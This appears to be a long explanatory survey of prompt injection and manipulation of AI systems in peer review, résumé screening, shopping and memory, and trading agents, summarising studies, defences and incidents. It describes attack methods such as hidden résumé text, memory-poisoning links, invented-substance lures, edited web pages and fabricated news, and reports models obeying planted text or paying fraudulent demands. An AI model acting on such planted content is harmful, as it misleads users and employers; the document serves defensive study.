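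The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires most papers to have an author who reviews other submissions. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 filled this role for papers still under consideration, and the organisers rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of submissions. This also penalised co-authors who may have had no part in the violation.

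The random choice of phrases was the main safeguard against false accusation. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, who developed the method, explain why looking for typical AI style would be unfair. Someone who naturally writes in that style would face the same accusation again and again. With random phrases, a person's style matters very little. If a human-written review happens to contain m phrases from a list of N, the chance that these include both of the two chosen ones is:

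m(m − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

For a review with ten of the 170,000 phrases, this is about three in a billion. Such a risk adds up over a conference's thousands of reviews, so Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A, which they put at one in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

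These safeguards make coincidence very unlikely, but they don't show how much of a review the AI wrote. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The method also misses many violations. A reviewer can remove the hidden text, reword the answer or use a model that ignores the instruction, though most models obeyed it more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. News of the method was public for almost the whole review period.

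NeurIPS adopted a similar trap in 2026, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers say they have told everyone who reported the text not to penalise the paper, but this does not help papers whose reviewers saw the text and did not report it.

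Auer also argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the prompts a poor mechanism that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and co-wrote the paper on the method, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from AI. Auer's objection about bad faith is weak at least in ICML's case, because the reviewers had agreed to the ban and hundreds broke it.

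According to The Transmitter, one of the phrases used at NeurIPS was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Atito reported the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same across those papers, the calculation that protected ICML's reviewers would not apply. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that would make the trap less effective, so outsiders cannot check the risk of false accusations.

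The trap works only if models follow instructions inside a paper, which is the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. If models learn to ignore all such instructions, they will resist requests for praise, but organisers will lose this way of catching forbidden AI use. The trap could still work if models refused to change their verdict but included a harmless phrase when instructed to.

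## Hiring: résumés written to steer the screener

Some job applicants hide text in résumés, much as some authors hide it in papers. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. About 1% contained hidden text that seemed designed to influence automated screening.

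The researchers sampled 83,277 résumés from a hireEZ product that matched applicants to jobs between July 2024 and November 2025. Another 113,405, dating back to July 2019, came from employers' applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications. The detector first used simple rules to find tiny type, text that nearly matched its background, and text that left almost no mark on the displayed page. A language model then classified each passage as deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 1.19% of the résumés from the hireEZ product and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems.

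To check these figures, the researchers ran a second detector on 62,029 of the résumés. Like PhantomLint, it compared the displayed page with the extracted text, and reviewers then inspected samples of the results. The first detector had flagged 1.28% of these résumés. Removing its estimated false alarms and adding the cases only the second detector caught gives about 1.17%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The reviewers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small is compatible with both detectors missing hidden text in up to 3% of résumés.

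In the employers' systems, the share of résumés written to steer the screener rose from 0.6% to 0.8% until the end of 2023 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the hireEZ product, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, although the number of such résumés still grew because more people applied. The paper's abstract, however, states that the practice has increased over the past one to two years, and Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm's advice to employers, repeats that it is growing.

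### Hidden qualifications and hidden commands

Most of the résumés flagged in Nordqvist (2026), *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, contained hidden lists of skills. Others contained hidden work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Nordqvist described the hidden text as instructions, but over 90% of the flagged résumés contained none. By the study's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common, so some of this text was probably meant for older software that searches for keywords.

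Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden qualifications work better than commands because of how screening systems process résumés. Many first sort the text into fields, such as skills, education and years of experience, then compare the fields with the job's requirements. A command to hire the applicant doesn't belong in any field, so the software may discard it before a model makes a judgement. A hidden claim of ten years' experience with a programming language goes into a field that the employer cares about.

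The explanation is plausible but untested. The résumés came with no record of who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to try the attacks on live systems. They also could not check whether the hidden claims were false. An applicant who hides a list of genuine skills is trying to influence the software with true information.

### A contest for places

A line planted in a résumé helps one applicant only at the expense of others, so how much it helps depends on what the others do. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested this by having two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. Some résumés included a sentence of praise that contained no new qualification, and others included a command to rank the applicant above everyone else.

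When all ten applicants had five years' experience and only one added praise to the résumé, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that applicant 4.16 places higher on average. The largest possible average gain for an applicant who starts at a random rank among ten is 4.5 places, so the praise nearly always put the applicant at or near the top. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, moved the applicant up by only 0.64 places when the résumé added praise, but by 2.36 when it added a command.

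The advantage shrank as more applicants copied the trick, and DeepSeek's success rate approached zero once about 80% of them had done so. A simplified contest shows why. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for three interviews. The screener ranks everyone with a planted line above everyone without one, and orders each group at random. If k applicants plant a line, their average rank is (k + 1) ÷ 2, compared with 5.5 when nobody does. Therefore:

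average gain in rank = 5.5 − (k + 1) ÷ 2 = (10 − k) ÷ 2

The gain is 4.5 places for a single applicant, 2.5 when five plant a line and zero when all ten do. The chances of an interview are:

| Applicants who plant a line | Chance with the line | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 9 | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | – |

Applicants still have a reason to cheat even though the gain falls as more of them do it. If nine applicants have planted a line, the tenth has a 30% chance with one and no chance without one. Baxi and colleagues measured each applicant's gain against a contest in which nobody cheated, so their figures do not show what honest applicants lose. At the rate found in real résumés, about two of every 200 applicants would have hidden text. Most employers would therefore have few applicants who cheat, which is when a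 successful trick helps an applicant most.

The researchers also tested a pool in which five applicants had ten years' experience and five had five years'. They conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This was true of praise, but a command moved a less experienced applicant up by an average of 6.50 places in DeepSeek's ranking. If the screener would otherwise have put the five less experienced applicants last, the largest possible average gain was seven places. In that case, the command removed nearly all of the advantage of five extra years' experience. The experiment covered one job and two models, and the models received both planted sentences directly, with no earlier stage that might have discarded them.

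### Four attacks on a candidate's rating

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared more kinds of hidden text. They paired real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and asked nine models to rate 150 pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then hid one of four kinds of text in the profile: a command to rate the candidate highly, keywords from the advertisement, an invented job, or a notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They counted an attack as successful if the candidate's rating rose.

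The table gives success rates for some of the models, first without a defence and then with a rule to reject anyone who tries to cheat.

| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% → 8.4% | 82.4% → 16.5% | 99.6% → 85.9% | 99.5% → 74.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% → 22.5% | 93.7% → 27.5% | 97.1% → 22.5% | 95.9% → 56.1% |
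| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% → 11.7% | 9.1% → 7.6% | 16.6% → 1.5% | 38.1% → 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% → 4.2% | 8.3% → 6.7% | 19.2% → 6.1% | 50.8% → 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% → 24.9% | 13.5% → 7.7% | 28.9% → 13.7% | 33.0% → 25.8% |

Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, but the differences in results are still informative. More reasoning made GPT-5 mini far more resistant. Keywords were the weakest attack on most models, although real applicants most often use hidden skills. An invented job worked better than a command in ten of the twelve configurations tested. This fits the idea that false qualifications are more effective, but these models read the whole profile at once, so the result cannot confirm the explanation about fields.

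The notice about relaxed requirements was usually the strongest attack, and the rule against cheating often did little to stop it. The notice looks like a false criterion, but it repeated its message about a dozen times in different forms and also told the model to rate everyone a strong match. The command attack was a single sentence, so some of the difference in strength may come from the repetition and extra commands. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, includes a purer false criterion, which asks the evaluator to accept related experience for now because someone will check any gaps later. This would be harder to recognise as cheating, since it names no verdict and sounds like ordinary office procedure.

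Hiring decisions have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to say how much harm a higher rating does. Three people with hiring experience rated 61 of the pairs. All three agreed on only 20, and in 19 of those they judged the candidate unsuitable. The models rated these 19 candidates a potential or strong match 5.3% of the time without an attack and 42.2% of the time with one. The sample is small, but it shows that the attacks did more than change the ratings of borderline candidates.

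Mu and colleagues also trained a model to resist manipulation by inserting unrelated instructions into 10,000 ordinary examples and teaching the model to point them out. The next table compares this training with the rule against cheating. The last row shows the share of candidates the model accepted when nobody had tampered with their profiles.

| | No defence | Rule | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
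| Command | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented job | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Relaxed requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The two defences together gave the best protection, but they cut acceptances of honest candidates from 46.2% to 26.8%. The paper reports this as a utility score of 80.6%, which understates the effect on those candidates, since about 42% fewer of them were accepted. Some of the improvement against attacks may also come from the model becoming stricter with everyone. An employer with plenty of applicants might not notice the loss of honest candidates, so anyone who adopts such a defence should first measure this loss on untampered résumés.

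### ResumeShield and its simulated screener

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a four-stage defence that needs no training. The first stage keeps only the text a reader would see on the page. The second removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets. The third deletes phrases that resemble commands to the screener. The fourth places the remaining text between two markers, called a fence, and the operator instructs the model in the prompt never to follow instructions inside it. The program also removes any copies of the markers from the résumé so an applicant cannot close the fence early.

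Barach tested it on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained a planted command. Half of the commands used familiar wording and half used paraphrases designed to evade the filter.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting commands only | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters, no fence | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

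The test used a short program as the screener instead of a language model, so the zero isn't decisive. The program divided the prompt into the operator's instructions, the text inside the fence and anything left over, then searched only the leftover text for commands. If it found one, it gave the candidate full marks. Otherwise it scored the fenced text on merit. Once the fence enclosed the whole résumé, no leftover text remained, so no command could succeed however it was worded.

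The software worked as designed, putting every test résumé inside the fence and letting none of the planted text out. But this doesn't show whether a real model would ignore instructions inside the fence, because the markers are just more tokens in its input. Warnings of this kind barely affected the Criteria Attack and only partly protected the models that Mu and colleagues tested. Training a model to ignore instructions inside such boundaries can make the boundaries more reliable, but an employer who rents a model usually can't do this.

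Barach acknowledges that a real model would sometimes obey fenced commands, but argues that separation should still beat filtering. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the simulation assumed that the model never obeys fenced commands. The filters let through 16.7% of attacks, so the fence alone would do better only if a real model obeyed fewer than about one in six of the commands inside it. An employer who doesn't know how often its model would obey them has good reason to use both the fence and the filters.

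The 16.7% equals 12 of the 72 attacks, which matches the number of paraphrased commands that the applicant had left visible or disguised only with odd characters. The figure doesn't generalize to filters as a whole because it depends on the mix of attacks. It would have been 100% if every attack had used those methods, and 0% if every attack had used white text.

### How many honest applicants a detector flags

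ResumeShield also includes a detector that flags suspicious résumés for a person to review. It found 68 of the 72 planted commands, a recall of 94.4%, and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean documents. The four it missed were paraphrased commands in visible text. Barach points out that this leaves applicants with a dilemma, because the detector is likely to catch a command they hide and a recruiter can see one they don't. This argument holds as long as a recruiter reads the résumés that the AI recommends.

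Very few applicants hide anything, so even a small false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Let b be the share of résumés with planted text, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate on honest résumés. Then:

share of flagged résumés with planted text = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contain planted text, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches about 94 of the 100 but also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest applicants, so slightly more than half of the people it flags are honest.

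The 1% is an assumption, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Zero false alarms in 32 documents is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. At 9%, the detector would flag 891 honest applicants, and fewer than one in ten of those flagged would have planted anything. The hireEZ detector did much better on real résumés, with an estimated false-alarm rate of about 0.18%, or 18 honest applicants in 10,000.

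Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which had hidden text, and the detectors did badly. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but at its reported precision of 0.9% it must also have flagged more than 9,000 résumés with no hidden text. PromptArmor raised only about five false alarms but caught just seven of the 100. It looks for commands, and most of the 100 contained only hidden qualifications.

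Barach therefore recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. The false alarms at hireEZ included decorative text and watermark fragments left by file converters, which a recruiter could dismiss at a glance. Automatic rejection would penalise applicants for the template or software they used.

Discarding hidden text before the model reads the résumé would stop most of the manipulation found at hireEZ, even if a detector missed it. Applicants could still make the same claims in visible text. ResumeShield would pass an invented job to the model as data, which is how the operator wants the model to treat a job history. The employer would have to contact the company named on the résumé to find out that the job never existed.

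## Purchases and services: planted memories and advertising aimed at agents

Sellers, like job applicants, compete for a few places at the top of a list. People increasingly ask AI assistants to compare products, hotels and software suppliers, so a company gains if the assistant already favours it. Some companies have tried to gain this advantage by planting favourable entries about themselves in the assistant's memory.

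### From a click to a stored preference

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to plant memories in users' AI assistants. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant through a link that contains a ready-made prompt. Most major assistants accept such links and put the prompt in the user's input box. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves this among the user's real preferences. Weeks later, when the user asks which product to buy, the assistant may favour the company because of what it saved.

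The attack begins as a false instruction, but only its result remains in memory. An injection filter that checks the later conversation would find only a note that the user appears to trust a certain company, not a command from an outsider. The original prompt is also hard to catch, because it arrives in the user's input box and so carries the user's authority. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among its safeguards, but this would help little here unless the assistant also recorded that the words came from a link. A simpler protection would be to ask the user before saving any memory that came from a link.

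Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store a complete sales pitch in the assistant's memory. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

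These figures count attempts, and may undercount them, because a search of email would miss any button whose link nobody had emailed. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the text or whether any recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The effect also varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The report is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies will try memory poisoning, but not that it has given users worse advice.

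Copilot filters known injection patterns and lets users view and delete saved memories. Microsoft advises users to check where AI links lead and to review what their assistant remembers. It advises security teams to search messages for links that lead to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search is easy to run, but a company could avoid it by choosing other words.

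### Planted text that spreads between users

A "Summarize with AI" link poisons the memory of one person's assistant, but a shop's recommendation system may keep memories that affect many customers. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou et al., 2026) studies experimental systems in which a language model keeps a written profile of every customer and every product, and revises both kinds of profile after each purchase or click. A product's profile comes to include the reasons earlier customers liked it, and these reasons can then enter the profiles of later customers.

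To test how far planted text could spread, the researchers put four unusual phrases in the profile of one invented customer, who took part in a single round of purchases and then left the system. Of the 100 other simulated customers, 2% had at least one of the phrases in their profile after the first round, and 38% did after the fifth. In a comparison run without the planted phrases, the share was 2%. The model rewrote the profiles in every round, but in each later round about four in five of the affected customers still had one of the phrases.

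A real merchant could not write directly to these profiles, so the researchers designed an attack that uses only public features of the shop. The merchant rewrites a product's description to include the reasons people like the best-sellers. A few fake accounts then buy or click on a series of popular products, and then the merchant's own. The system itself records a connection between the products and passes it on, so the merchant doesn't need to plant an instruction.

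The researchers measured how often the product ranked in a customer's top 20 out of 100 candidates. The attack averaged 38.4% across six tests, compared with 19.9% for the best rival attack in each test. But random ranking would give 20%. In the top 10, where random ranking would give 10%, the attack averaged only 11.6%. The products were unpopular and probably started well below chance, but the paper does not report how often they ranked that high without an attack, so the true gain is unknown.

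The attack also needed one fake account for every 20 real customers. With five fake accounts among 500 customers, the top-20 figure fell to 12.4%. All the systems used the older GPT-4o-mini. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that planted text can spread through shared memories, but it gives little evidence of how much a merchant would gain in a real shop. TrustRAG, which works on the memories, was the most effective of the four defences tested. It reduced the top-20 figure on one dataset from 46.1% to 13.8%.

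### A true claim about an invented substance

An attacker can exploit behaviour that an assistant's developers wanted, even if the assistant has no memory and ignores every planted command. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) calls this an on-policy attack, because the model is still following its "policy", the way it has learned to behave. In the paper's example, a seller truthfully states that a product contains no "blizyester", a substance that does not exist. The shopper's agent does not recognise the word, so it searches the web and finds pages the seller planted, which link blizyester to dementia. It then prefers this product to rivals whose descriptions do not mention blizyester.

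The attack relies on three behaviours: the agent is open to unfamiliar concepts, since new ones appear after its training ends; it is cautious about possible harm; and it gives a clear ranking instead of hedging. Each is desirable by itself, and developers train for all three, although the experiment did not establish that training produced them. The word has to be invented so that nothing the model learned in training contradicts the warning and no genuine pages compete with the planted ones in a search.

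The listing contains no commands, false statements or criticism of competitors, so it follows the usual rules of online marketplaces. The false evidence is on other websites, which the marketplace does not control.

Davidson and colleagues tested the attack on real listings for beauty products, food supplements, jobs and holiday rentals. In each trial, a model ranked seven options, one of which carried a "does not contain" claim or its equivalent, such as a statement that a job does not involve some invented procedure. The researchers recorded how often the model ranked this option in the top two. A random ranking would do so 28.6% of the time. Since models do not rank at random, the researchers compared each result with the result for the same list without the claim. They tested eight commercial models released between October 2025 and May 2026, with 250 trials for each main combination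 of model and dataset.

The researchers gave the model an invented research abstract, either in the user's message or as the result of a simulated search. They did not plant any pages on the web. The table shows the top-two rate averaged over the models, with the altered option in the middle of the list.

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim, with the warning in the user's message before the listings | Claim, with the warning as a search result |
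|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 100% | 56% |
| Job postings | 40% | 93% | 50% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 71% | 46% |
| Supplements | 23% | 99% | 35% |

The claim alone made no significant difference for most models and datasets, so the first column is close to the normal rate. A warning in the user's message worked almost every time, but a seller cannot normally write there. The last column shows the realistic case, with rates 5 to 17 percentage points higher than in the first.

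The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable on most datasets. With GPT-5.4, the Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the option usually did no better than normal after the search, and sometimes did worse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to give search results less weight than the user's words.

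Position in the list mattered too. When the warning appeared as a search result, the altered supplement reached the top two in 53% of trials if it was listed first and 35% if it was in the middle. With the claim alone, the figures were 39% and 23%, so most of the gap between positions did not depend on the warning.

An attack can also hurt the seller who uses it. Let b be the share of options that would have been in the top two anyway, x the share of those that the attack pushes out, and e the share of the other options that it pulls in. Then:

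top-two rate = b × (1 − x) + (1 − b) × e

If 30% of options start in the top two, and the attack pushes out 20% of them but pulls in 40% of the rest, the share that end up in the top two is 24% + 28% = 52%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini often pushed out beauty products and supplements that had started in the top two. The attack is therefore riskier for a seller whose product already ranks well than for the seller of a poor product, who has little to lose.

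### Why capable models were exposed

The warning can mislead an agent only if the agent looks for it. When the researchers supplied a search tool and allowed one query, the stronger model from each company searched for the invented term more often than the weaker one. More reasoning effort generally increased the search rate too. Both Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro searched readily, so the models most easily misled by the warning were also likely to find it.

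Davidson and colleagues describe these search rates as lower bounds, because an agent allowed more queries might search for the term later. But the agent's instructions included taking whatever steps it needed to be confident about the ingredients or conditions, which probably encouraged it to search. An ordinary shopping request might lead to fewer searches. The experiment also did not test whether planted pages would turn up in a live search, though this seems likely for a word that appears nowhere else.

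In their explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models accepted the warning at face value in 70% to 100% of responses on each dataset, except for Haiku on rentals, at 50%. Opus often added that a rival's silence did not prove its product was free of the substance. The planted abstract had supplied this argument, so it gave the agent a false standard of judgement as well as false evidence. The beauty products came with full ingredient lists, and in one response Opus noted that none of the seven contained the substance but still gave credit to the one that guaranteed its absence.

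Vigilance may explain little of the GPT models' resistance. The models did not mention the claim in their explanations in 50% to 66% of responses about products and at least 94% of those about jobs and rentals. When they did mention it, they often treated it as clumsy writing. Some of the resistance on rentals came from a misunderstanding, because the invented terms sounded like tenant protections and several models took "not subject to" one of them as a drawback. A seller who chose a term without that association might have more success.

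When asked about the planted abstract, seven of the eight models called it fake in at least 98% of trials, and the eighth did so in 80%. During the ranking task with a simulated search, however, no model identified the manipulation in more than 10% of its explanations on any dataset. Having the agent check whether a source is genuine before using it therefore looks promising, but this is untested as a defence, and the researchers had not tried to make their abstracts especially convincing. More reasoning effort alone made little difference.

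Telling agents to distrust every unfamiliar term would not work, because they would also ignore genuine new ingredients and laws. The researchers had the models score real and invented names for how real they seemed. For long-established concepts, the real name scored higher in at least 98% of pairs. For concepts that became public in 2026, after the models' known training data ended, the share fell to 56–71%, where guessing would give 50%.

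The experiment also casts doubt on Microsoft's suggestion that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. About 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented term described an effect that didn't match the actual change in ranking. In one case, Opus labeled the planted text as fabricated but still promoted the product.

### Moving a business to first place by editing one page

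Many sellers would find it easier to make false claims on a page they control. Caville, Kayser and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026). They asked each model four questions, such as which five restaurants were the best in a large city, and saved the web pages it found. They then chose a business that the model had left out, or in one case ranked last, and edited one page that mentioned it, leaving the others unchanged. An attacking model had up to twenty attempts to move the business into first place, and saw the new ranking after each attempt.

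The attack succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. In 160 runs with the original pages, the business never came first. The 50% success rate is somewhat inflated because 32 of the trials used only techniques that had done well earlier. In the 92 trials that covered all 23 techniques, the rate was 43.5%, with 60.9% against Haiku and 26.1% against Sonnet. None of these trials succeeded against Sonnet on the first attempt, so every success against it required retrying. When the researchers reused the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 93.6% of the time with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet.

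Claims generally worked better than commands. Visible text that ranked or praised the business succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions to the model succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes identified a command as an injection and named the page it came from. It had more trouble identifying claims, which look like ordinary web content.

In one trial, the attacking model promoted a wildlife tour operator that Sonnet had left out of its top three. It first hid general praise in the titles of links, which had little lasting effect. Sonnet had justified its other choices with ratings and review counts, so the attacking model then invented similar figures for the operator. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet described the figures as the operator's own claims. Two attempts later, the operator ranked first, and Sonnet stated the invented figures as fact, without indicating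 that they came from an interested party.

The experiment gave the edited page directly to the model, whereas a live search might rank the page lower or omit it. It also covered only two models, both from one company. Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a ranking that no independent source supports, but they did not test this. Defences that combine evidence from separate sources use the same principle.

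### Web pages that ask agents to pay

Criminals have begun to target agents that can spend money. In mid-2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a live website that posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. Text outside the visible area of the page told agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Data meant for search engines repeated the demand and included a payment link. The site also asked human visitors to pay, and anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. The same person or group had ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

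Zscaler, a security company, tested the page on an agent that could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results come from Zscaler's own sandbox, though the company calls them evidence of "measurable real-world impact". According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the page requested, so no agent is known to have paid in real use. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the sums may be small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

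A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

Banker recommends human approval for every payment. This would stop an agent from paying unnoticed, but a busy developer might well approve a $3 charge that the agent described as a required licence. It would not stop an agent from recommending the false DeBank site to a user, who might then hand over far more than $3. For well-known services, the operator could give the agent a list of genuine addresses, because having the real site prevented the error in Zscaler's tests.

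### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Every advertisement tries to influence a choice, so an advertisement aimed at agents is not wrong merely because it influences them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between content that gives readers claims to assess and content that bypasses their judgement by exploiting how they process information. Consumer protection already limits some uses of content that bypasses people's judgement. The distinction is harder to apply to agents, because researchers know much less about what bypasses an agent's judgement. A seller can also test an advertisement repeatedly on almost the same agent until it works. The on-policy attack does not fit either category neatly, because the agent assessed the claim by looking it up and drew a fairly sensible conclusion from false evidence.

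A more practical test is whether the user would still accept the reason for a recommendation after learning where it came from. Users would stop caring whether a label mentioned blizyester if they learned that no product contains it. They would probably delete a preference if they discovered that a button had written it into their assistant's memory. But a traveller who learned that a hotel had advertised a genuine award might still count the award in its favour.

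Most of the attacks described here fail this test because they depend on familiar deceptions, such as a concealed request, an invented health warning, a made-up rating or a fake account. True, visible text that a seller has refined through repeated trials on an agent is a harder case. Caville and colleagues did not test whether truthful edits could move a business up the ranking. The experiments on paper laundering suggest that such edits might, since rewriting alone raised the scores that AI reviewers gave to unchanged research. People may not notice such rewriting. In a test by Hao and colleagues, 20 participants flagged 21.9% of the attack's product descriptions as manipulated, and 19.3% of the originals.

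Marketplace rules do not yet address the problem. Davidson and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the policies of 15 platforms for products, jobs and rentals, and checked samples of its work. All 15 required sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, and eight also prohibited tricks, such as hidden text, for raising a listing's search ranking. None banned content designed to steer an AI agent. They recommend adding such a ban, which would make the seller responsible for the manipulation. They concede that checking what every listing might lead an agent to search for would cost too much, but think occasional checks could deter sellers. They also want developers to test agents' caution, openness and decisiveness together, because testing each separately would miss this attack.

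A ban on all text written to influence agents would also stop an honest seller from rewriting a confusing description so that assistants understand it. A narrower ban could forbid concealed instructions and any claim that relies on false material published elsewhere. The narrower ban would cover the blizyester listing, even though every word of it is true.

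## Trading agents and fabricated news

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. In three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The AP disclosed the breach within ten minutes, ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports, and the market recovered the same day. The speed of the fall pointed to trading algorithms that scan online text, according to Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*.

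Those hackers needed a trusted account, but a false report in April 2025 began without one. The report, that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, spread on X and then reached CNBC and Reuters. Euronews (2025) traced the earliest version it could find to an account with 800 followers. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, according to GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025).

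AI agents now trade for ordinary investors. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood began offering them to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September 2026. Customers choose between GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 and give instructions in plain English. An agent can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight. It trades from a separate account, and customers can limit the size of its trades and choose whether it must ask before each one. Over 150,000 customers had already connected their own agents through an earlier, more technical version.

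### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena tested how easily invented news could steer such an agent. Their October 2026 paper describes the agent as a function from market data and text to an order:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is the day's market data for a stock, including its price and technical indicators, and x is text from news and social media. The action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two values are the prices at which the agent will close the trade to secure a gain or limit a loss. The agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, which is prompted to follow price trends.

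The attacker can add text to x by posting on a channel that the agent reads, but cannot touch m. For a false story A about a given stock, the success rate over R runs is:

attack success rate = (1 ÷ R) × Σ 1[π(m, x + A) ≠ π(m, x)]

The term in the sum is 1 when the story changes the action or the quantity, and 0 otherwise. To rule out random variation, the researchers also ran the agent 150 times with no attack, and its decision never changed.

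The whole study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. The table shows the results of the main comparison, which used ten runs for each pairing of text and stock.

| Planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One false event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
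| A claim that opinion has turned for or against the company | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| Commands to the agent (prompt injection) | 13.8% |

Two stories of about 30 words changed the decision on every stock in every run. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Neither story named the company, and adding the name made no difference. Repeated runs on one stock are nearly identical, so Wang and Saxena treat the 15 stocks as the sample. With that sample size, the result is compatible with a true rate of changed decisions between 78% and 100%.

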